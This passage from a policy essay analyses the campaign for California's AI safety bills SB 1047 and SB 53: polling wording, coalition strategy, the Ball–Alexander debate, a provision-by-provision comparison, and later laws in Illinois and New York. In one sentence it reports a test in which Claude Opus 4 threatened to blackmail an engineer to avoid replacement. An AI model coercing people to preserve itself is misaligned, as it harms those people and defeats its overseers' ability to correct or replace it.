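Both sides also claimed public support, and each cited polling as evidence. The sponsors most often quoted David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), whose published summary does not name the client. Opponents released a poll by the firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt summarized in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

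The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran several more polls, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After critics objected to its earlier questions, AIPI wrote new ones with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Economic Security Project Action, the parent organization of Economic Security California, paid YouGov for a national poll, the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

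| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What people heard first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | The testing duty and the disasters it might prevent | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for startups, jobs leaving | 28% | 46% |
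| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same as Binder | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI, with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | A description and arguments agreed by both sides | 62% | 25% |

Support among likely California voters was 77 percent in one poll and 28 percent in another less than three months later. The gap must come mostly from how differently the pollsters described the bill, since hardly anyone can have changed their mind that fast about a bill most people had barely heard of.

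Binder asked, without naming SB 1047, about requiring companies developing the most powerful AI to test for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could be used to disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The question did not mention cost, open models or startups. This wording probably encouraged people to say yes, though 23 percent did not.

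Bold Decision used wording that was more biased, in the opposite direction. It first told people that AI could bring $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs to California within five years. It then said the bill would create an agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats". It also said such rules might drive companies away, but didn't mention safety, weapons or cyberattacks.

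The agency was in the bill's text at the time, although Wiener dropped it days later. But the claim about startups was misleading, because the bill's cost thresholds excluded nearly all of them.

The same thing happened with questions about who should regulate AI. Binder found that 86 percent of voters called state safety rules an important priority. In Bold Decision's poll, people preferred federal to state policy by 51 percent to 25. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent said yes while 34 percent wanted to leave it to the federal government. All three results can be true, since many people would like a national law but would accept a Californian one if Congress didn't act.

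The jointly worded poll is the best single measure. Ball had every reason to make sure the case against the bill was fair, and the question included opponents' own arguments that SB 1047 would hurt open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Respondents still supported the bill by 62 percent to 25, with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Online panels have their own biases, but even a sizable bias would not erase a 37-point lead.

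The sponsors kept quoting the higher numbers. In the version of his opinion article that the Santa Monica Daily Press printed as *California must not fall for tech industry's false choices on AI safety*, Gandhi used 82 percent, Binder's result after voters had been told more about the bill's main provisions. Economic Security Project Action's headline figure of 80 percent came from a question that let people choose only between signing and rejecting the bill. The preceding question, which allowed "not sure", found 78 percent in favor. The poll's sample was also national, so most respondents could not vote for or against Newsom.

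Its press release also cited a Latino Community Foundation survey in which 75 percent of the state's Latino voters supported SB 1047. The foundation had endorsed the bill, so this was another poll by a supporter, but an outside ally had given the campaign some help.

### Popular, but not a reason to change one's vote

Legislators know that people can support a bill in a survey without letting it affect their vote. In July AIPI asked Californians how they would respond if their state representative supported SB 1047. About 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. The 38 percent is probably too high, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about AI. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other subjects.

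AIPI ran another poll while Anthropic was asking for changes to the bill. It found that 65 percent supported the bill as written and 23 percent wanted a less strict version. Wiener still weakened the bill in several places. He was trying to get it past legislators and the governor, and evidently thought companies' objections would influence them more than a poll would.

Economic Security California's contribution did not stand out with the public either. In AIPI's July survey, 54 percent supported a public computing platform, compared with 70 percent for making developers liable for catastrophes and 73 percent for an emergency shutdown capability. Few people opposed the platform, and the gap was mostly due to the 35 percent who were unsure about it.

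The September poll was worse for the group's message. In it, 54 percent of respondents worried more about bad actors using AI, and 31 percent worried more about the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed models. The second worry was Economic Security California's own message, but by then Ball's side was using it as an argument against the bill.

### What would count as evidence

One way to detect an effect on opinion would be to ask similar people the same question before and after the allies joined. AIPI's July and September polls are the closest to this. Support rose from 59 to 62 percent and opposition from 20 to 25 percent, but these changes are small enough to be chance, and the wording and sample also changed. Binder and Economic Security Project Action asked almost identical questions and got results of 77 and 78 percent, but Binder polled Californians and Economic Security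 Project Action polled the whole country. As far as these comparisons can show, opinion did not change during the most intense months of the campaign.

An experiment would be better. A pollster could randomly assign people to four groups, tell the first that AI safety researchers backed the bill, the second that a youth organization did, the third that an economic justice group did, and the fourth that all three did, and then compare their answers. The same design could also test messages about bioweapons, Big Tech or the next generation.

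One question in the poll by AIPI and Ball came close to testing whether the names behind each side affected opinion. It listed most of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and SEIU California among the bill's supporters, and Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, academics and startups among its critics. It also summarized each side's case. Respondents sided with the supporters by 48 percent to 33, a narrower lead than the 54 to 28 when the same people judged a set of arguments without the names.

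Nearly all of the lost ground was among Democrats. They had preferred the supporters' arguments by 37 points, but sided with the supporters by only 18 once they heard who was on each side. The lead among Republicans barely moved, from 11 points to nine. Pelosi's name may explain the drop among Democrats, and so may Musk's. If Pelosi's did, a well-known union's support did not make up for her opposition. But the two questions differed in more than the names, everyone heard both lists together, and the pollsters didn't mention any of the three sponsors, so the result can't show how much SEIU or Encode Justice helped win over the public.

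Surveys from the following two years covered AI regulation more generally. Carnegie California (2025) found anxiety about AI's effects and substantial agreement between the state's Republicans and Democrats. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of a Republican congressman's California district, reported that a majority opposed his efforts to weaken protections against catastrophic risk. Both are consistent with 2024, when voters of both parties liked the idea of safety rules. Neither tested SB 1047's messages or messengers, and by then two more years of experience with AI could have changed people's views more than any campaign.

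## Whether the broad alliance diluted the aim, and what SB 53 shows

Even if the alliance won few votes for SB 1047, it could have changed what the AI safety community asked for. Allies have their own demands, and a group may give up what it cares about most to keep its allies. People on both sides of the bill argued about this soon after the veto. SB 53, the weaker law that Newsom signed a year later, helps show who was right, because two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned to support it with a much broader coalition.

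### Ball's warning and Alexander's reply

After the veto, some supporters told the technology industry that it had rejected the mildest deal it would ever get. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, they threatened that anti-technology socialists would design the next bill. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for one large AI bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation.

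Dean Ball thought an alliance between people in AI safety and people who simply disliked AI could work politically, but he hoped nobody would pursue it. In his view, most people in AI safety liked science and technology and were wary of heavy state intervention in the economy. He thought they had begun to form such an alliance with the actors, and that it would make them "just another generic left-wing cause". He expected the alliance to push for sweeping rules on how people use AI. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces instead, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and thought serious work on any one of them would probably produce something sensible.

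Scott Alexander replied that coalition partners don't have to agree on everything. He wrote that the United States and its allies had worked with some unsavory socialists to defeat the Nazis while staying committed to capitalism and democracy. He also thought SB 1047 had removed an obstacle on the left, where many people had suspected safety advocates of working for the tech companies. He proposed comparing what Ball's side and the socialists each offered and taking the better deal.

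Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 a good deal. Alexander's more practical argument was that the big companies ignored these concessions and kept telling people the bill would ruin California. He thought Ball needed to show that some group of opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker version.

Alexander also noted that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index, even though prediction markets had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law. This suggests investors did not expect the bill to do much damage to large companies. It is little evidence of how the bill would have affected open models, which were many opponents' main concern.

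Ball and Alexander treated whom to work with and how much to ask for as a single choice. The two are separate, because a broad coalition can support a narrow bill, which is roughly what happened with SB 53 in 2025.

### Revanur on the lowest common denominator

In 2026 Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours asked Sneha Revanur about the risk that partners with different interests will support only the little they all agree on. Revanur called it a fair concern and said Encode limited the risk by keeping "very clear internal bright lines" about what it would support and telling partners when a proposal had crossed one. When an ally wanted help with a child safety bill, for example, Nathan Calvin checked what the bill would do to free speech.

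She also relied on trust built over time. Partners who had worked with Encode for a year would call with an objection to a line of the bill, listen to the explanation and often accept it. She thought outsiders underestimated how much this trust mattered.

Revanur's example shows how Encode avoids backing an ally's flawed bill. But Qureshi worried that allies would weaken Encode's own aims, and Revanur gave no example of Encode refusing to let them. Her point about trust is plausible, but it fits her recent alliances better than SB 1047. The entertainers joined that campaign in its last days, which left little time to build the kind of relationship she described.

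### The sponsors who came back

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 53 still had only two parts in April 2025, CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and no one had sent the committee a timely letter of opposition. Economic Security California had reason to return as a sponsor, since CalCompute was its own cause. Encode returned too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor.

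The three sponsors and several other groups sent the committee a joint letter, and the printed extract deals only with whistleblowers. They argued that nondisclosure agreements could stop employees from reporting a danger to the government. Existing law mainly protected people who reported lawbreaking, but AI was so lightly regulated that a company could do something dangerous without breaking any law. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns. Economic Security California had endorsed a safety argument unrelated to market power.

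The sponsors' announcements didn't explain why the Action Fund was missing. Neither it nor the Center for AI Safety was on the official lists of supporters that April or September. Former Action Fund staff were still involved, however. Encode AI (2025) identified Thomas Woodside as a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, and Calvin was by then Encode's general counsel. The campaign therefore kept much of the Action Fund's expertise. It is unclear whether their departures from the Action Fund caused its absence or resulted from it.

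Economic Security California had grown closer to its partners. It had announced SB 1047 in February 2024 without naming the other sponsors, but Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) thanked both co-sponsors and described a "multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety". The group's priorities had changed less. When the Assembly passed SB 53, it described CalCompute before the safety rules.

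The wider coalition changed more. In April 2025, 13 organizations besides the sponsors had registered support for SB 53. By 11 September there were 51, according to the Assembly privacy committee. By a rough count, half of the 51 were unions, privacy groups, youth organizations, parents' and children's groups or others from outside both AI safety and business, compared with about a tenth of SB 1047's supporters in June 2024. The new supporters included the state's federation of labor unions and the University of California. TechEquity, which had not registered a position on SB 1047 by June 2024, also supported SB 53, as did Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to the earlier bill.

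### What remained of SB 1047

In July 2025 Wiener added transparency rules for the largest AI companies, based on a report by experts the governor had convened. Legislators then changed the bill several more times. The version Newsom signed compares with SB 1047 as follows:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Models that took more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
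| Testing | Assess each model before release; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Publish a plan for assessing risks, follow it and summarize the results |
| Shutdown | Companies must be able to shut down copies they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for a repeat violation, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
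| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Internal use of models | No use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
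| CalCompute | A plan by January 2026, if a budget paid for it | A plan by January 2027, on the same condition |

The biggest loss from SB 1047 was its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a large company writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking the plan. But the law sets no particular standard for the plan, so a company with a weak but honest one would comply. The company can also rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is still more than a voluntary promise, because the company can no longer quietly ignore its plan or make misleading claims about the risks.

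The law also does little to make companies pay for harm. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, since the state can fine a company for a missing document or a late report even if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused or threatened harm.

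In July, the Assembly privacy committee amended SB 53 to require annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give a new auditing industry time to grow, but the September amendments removed the requirement. They also narrowed whistleblower protection so that it no longer covered contractors, including outside testers and auditors. An engineer who happened to discover a danger but had no responsibility for safety would not be protected either.

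Revanur was proudest of how the bill treats internal use. A company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all, so rules that begin at release can miss serious risks. She told 80,000 Hours that industry had wanted to remove this part of the bill and that it survived mainly because Encode and its allies negotiated hard. The changes in the text only partly fit her account. The July version would have made companies publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. Under the final version, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The governor's experts had also drawn attention to internal use.

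Of the three co-sponsors, the Action Fund got the least of what it wanted from SB 53. It had wanted the state to require precautions and outside checks, but the law mostly requires companies to describe their own. Encode got more, because the public can now read the companies' safety plans and the state learns about serious incidents.

Economic Security California kept CalCompute almost intact, although the pricing provisions didn't return. The revenue threshold also served its interest in competition, because a new company trying to catch up with Google can train a very large model and not take on the full set of duties until it has substantial revenue. That answers much of the complaint that safety rules would protect the largest companies.

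The broad alliance doesn't appear to have diluted the aim, even though an ally's project, CalCompute, survived and the core safety rules didn't. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the later cuts were meant to address opponents' concerns. These changes removed the audits and the contractors' protection, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, among other things. There is no sign that a union, a parents' group or Economic Security California asked for any of them. CalCompute probably survived because it cost nothing until the state chose to fund it, and because few people objected to it.

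A broad coalition could still lose an audit clause without any member wanting it gone, and this more modest version of the charge is harder to dismiss. About half of SB 53's registered supporters worked mainly on something other than catastrophic risk. A parents' group, for example, may be happy to sign a letter but unwilling to use up a favor with a legislator to save the clause. The record doesn't show how hard each group fought for the audits.

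SB 53 also partly supports each side of the 2024 argument. The safety movement did not back an omnibus AI bill, and the law contains none of the sweeping rules on AI uses that Ball feared. It mainly covers whistleblower protection and transparency, two of the three pieces he had suggested. But the sponsors got it passed with more unions and technology critics as allies than before, which Alexander had been willing to accept. Alexander had also doubted that a weaker bill would win over opponents, and he was about half right. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes, but Newsom signed it.

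### Why Newsom signed this one

The legislature passed both bills, so the main question is why the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Qureshi put to Revanur the skeptic's view that SB 53 was weaker, politicians were already more worried about AI, and Encode's work may have made little difference. Revanur said these were fair criticisms and that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". She conceded that the sponsors had negotiated away the audits, which she considered central to the bill.

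But she argued that the work on SB 1047 "just had a delayed payoff". Through it, the sponsors had learned how to run a coalition and built a working relationship with Wiener's office, legislators had become familiar with the subject, and Newsom had taken notice. She thought one could even argue that SB 53 would not have passed as it did without SB 1047.

The best support for this is the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after his veto. He would have had much less reason to convene it if SB 1047 had never reached him. This supports the earlier campaign as a whole, though not necessarily its breadth. A bill sponsored only by the Action Fund might have led to the same group if it had also reached Newsom.

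Revanur partly undercut her own claim by saying that advocates could make things worse by being too aggressive too soon, and that SB 1047 "might have had some of that effect". The mere mention of liability had set off opposition. If she is right, SB 1047 may have made SB 53 possible but also made it harder to include strong terms in it.

The working group's three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047. Its final report of 17 June 2025 favored a policy of "trust, but verify", with more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but did not endorse a bill. About three weeks later, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 that matched the report. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on advice he had asked for. Revanur herself said the report supplied the "core bones" of SB 53.

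SB 53 did not follow all of the group's advice. The group emphasized independent evaluation, but legislators dropped the audits. The group also cautioned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek could build influential and risky models. SB 53 still put most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

Newsom's 2024 complaint about SB 1047's narrow scope looks weaker because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and then exempts smaller companies from most of the rules. He may have thought a narrow scope mattered less in a milder law, but he was evidently willing to accept one. SB 53's milder terms better explain why he signed it.

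Anthropic's support probably helped SB 53, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the bill's terms. In its letter, which the Assembly committee quoted, the company preferred disclosure to "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic had also come to view SB 1047 favorably by the end, but Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI no longer formally opposed SB 53, but Revanur said the company was still lobbying against the bill.

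AI models had also become more capable. The working group wrote that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown in the few months since its March draft. Assembly staff described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Revanur agreed that new reasoning models had already made people in Sacramento anxious. This alarm helps explain why legislators wanted to pass a bill, but it should also have made it easier to keep the audits, which legislators dropped.

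The experts' report and SB 53's weaker terms therefore best explain why the governor signed it. The campaign for SB 1047 mattered mostly because it led to the report.

### CalCompute without a budget

Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) praised CalCompute as a "public option" that would dilute the power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Teri Olle said the state now had "an investment in the computing power" for AI that served the public, but the law did not fund one. LegiScan's *Bill Text* marks the law as containing no appropriation, and the CalCompute section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, takes effect only once a budget or another measure provides the money.

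CalCompute made little progress in the spring of 2026. In April, the Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration's *Agenda* (2026) included a Department of Technology request for carrying out SB 53. It did not list CalCompute among the items for the Government Operations Agency, which was supposed to house the planning consortium. In May, the UC CalCompute Coalition, an independent group that supports the project, reported that nobody had yet appointed the consortium's 14 members. The consortium's plan was due in about seven months. The coalition was looking for candidates and lobbying for funding.

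California's universities have begun considering other ways to get computing power. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reported in November that the community colleges were asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California was considering something similar but had made no formal proposal, and had just announced another deal to give students ChatGPT. CalCompute was meant to reduce this kind of dependence on large companies.

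The provisions Economic Security California wanted survived most fully in the text of SB 53, but they have had the least effect so far. The safety rules were weaker than the sponsors wanted, but companies have to follow them. So far, the alliance seems to have benefited the economic group less than its safety partners.

### Stronger laws elsewhere?

Qureshi also suggested that compromise in California could lower expectations everywhere, since other states and Congress might copy a weak SB 53. Revanur replied that the opposite was happening. The Illinois legislature had passed a bill with outside audits the day before, and she thought other states felt safer going further once California had acted.

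Illinois's governor signed the bill in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before the date California's legislators considered and then dropped. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, although Qureshi noted that the company had opposed audits during the fight over SB 53. Revanur credited pressure from OpenAI's employees and outside groups for the change, and said she would not claim that Encode's relationship with the company was the whole reason.

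New York's experience supports her less clearly. The RAISE Act, a similar law, set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones when the legislature passed it, according to the Assembly committee's comparison of the two bills. By November 2026, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gave the maximum for a first violation as $1 million, the same as in SB 53, and the law applied to companies above the same $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept a faster, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's law may have made it easier for New York to act but also given it a weaker model to copy.

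Revanur accepted that SB 53 would not be enough as a national standard. She acknowledged that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so she valued the law more for getting states to build the capacity to regulate than for requiring these plans. Building that capacity will take time, because state agencies often lack AI experts and the means to protect the labs' secrets.

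### The alliance against federal preemption

Encode's largest coalition formed to defend laws like these against federal preemption, which would override state rules on AI or forbid new ones. In 2025, a budget bill in the US Senate included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Encode led five open letters against the ban in a month and a half, with support from more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. The ban did not become law, though it is hard to say how much the letters contributed.

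By Revanur's count, the coalition was fighting the third attempt at preemption in 2026. It included conservatives who put family first, mothers whose children had died after becoming attached to AI companions, and singers and actors who feared voice cloning. One of her colleagues ran monthly calls for hundreds of allies, and Encode worked closely with another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The mix of aims helped here, because the other side had failed to find an offer that satisfied any important part of the coalition.

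Ball had warned about this kind of alliance, and this one is even broader than he imagined because it reaches well beyond the left. Encode has not had to give up its views on catastrophic risk, but the alliance hasn't had to agree on a law either. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that people with very different goals find it much easier to unite against a common enemy than to support the same thing.

A federal bill could test that. Revanur wants Congress to go further than California and Illinois, and she said the coalition would not negotiate over anything weaker than existing state laws. But Congress could offer parents and performers the protections they want in a law that also overrides SB 53. Parents and performers would then have to decide whether to reject that law to keep SB 53's rules about biological weapons and rogue AI.
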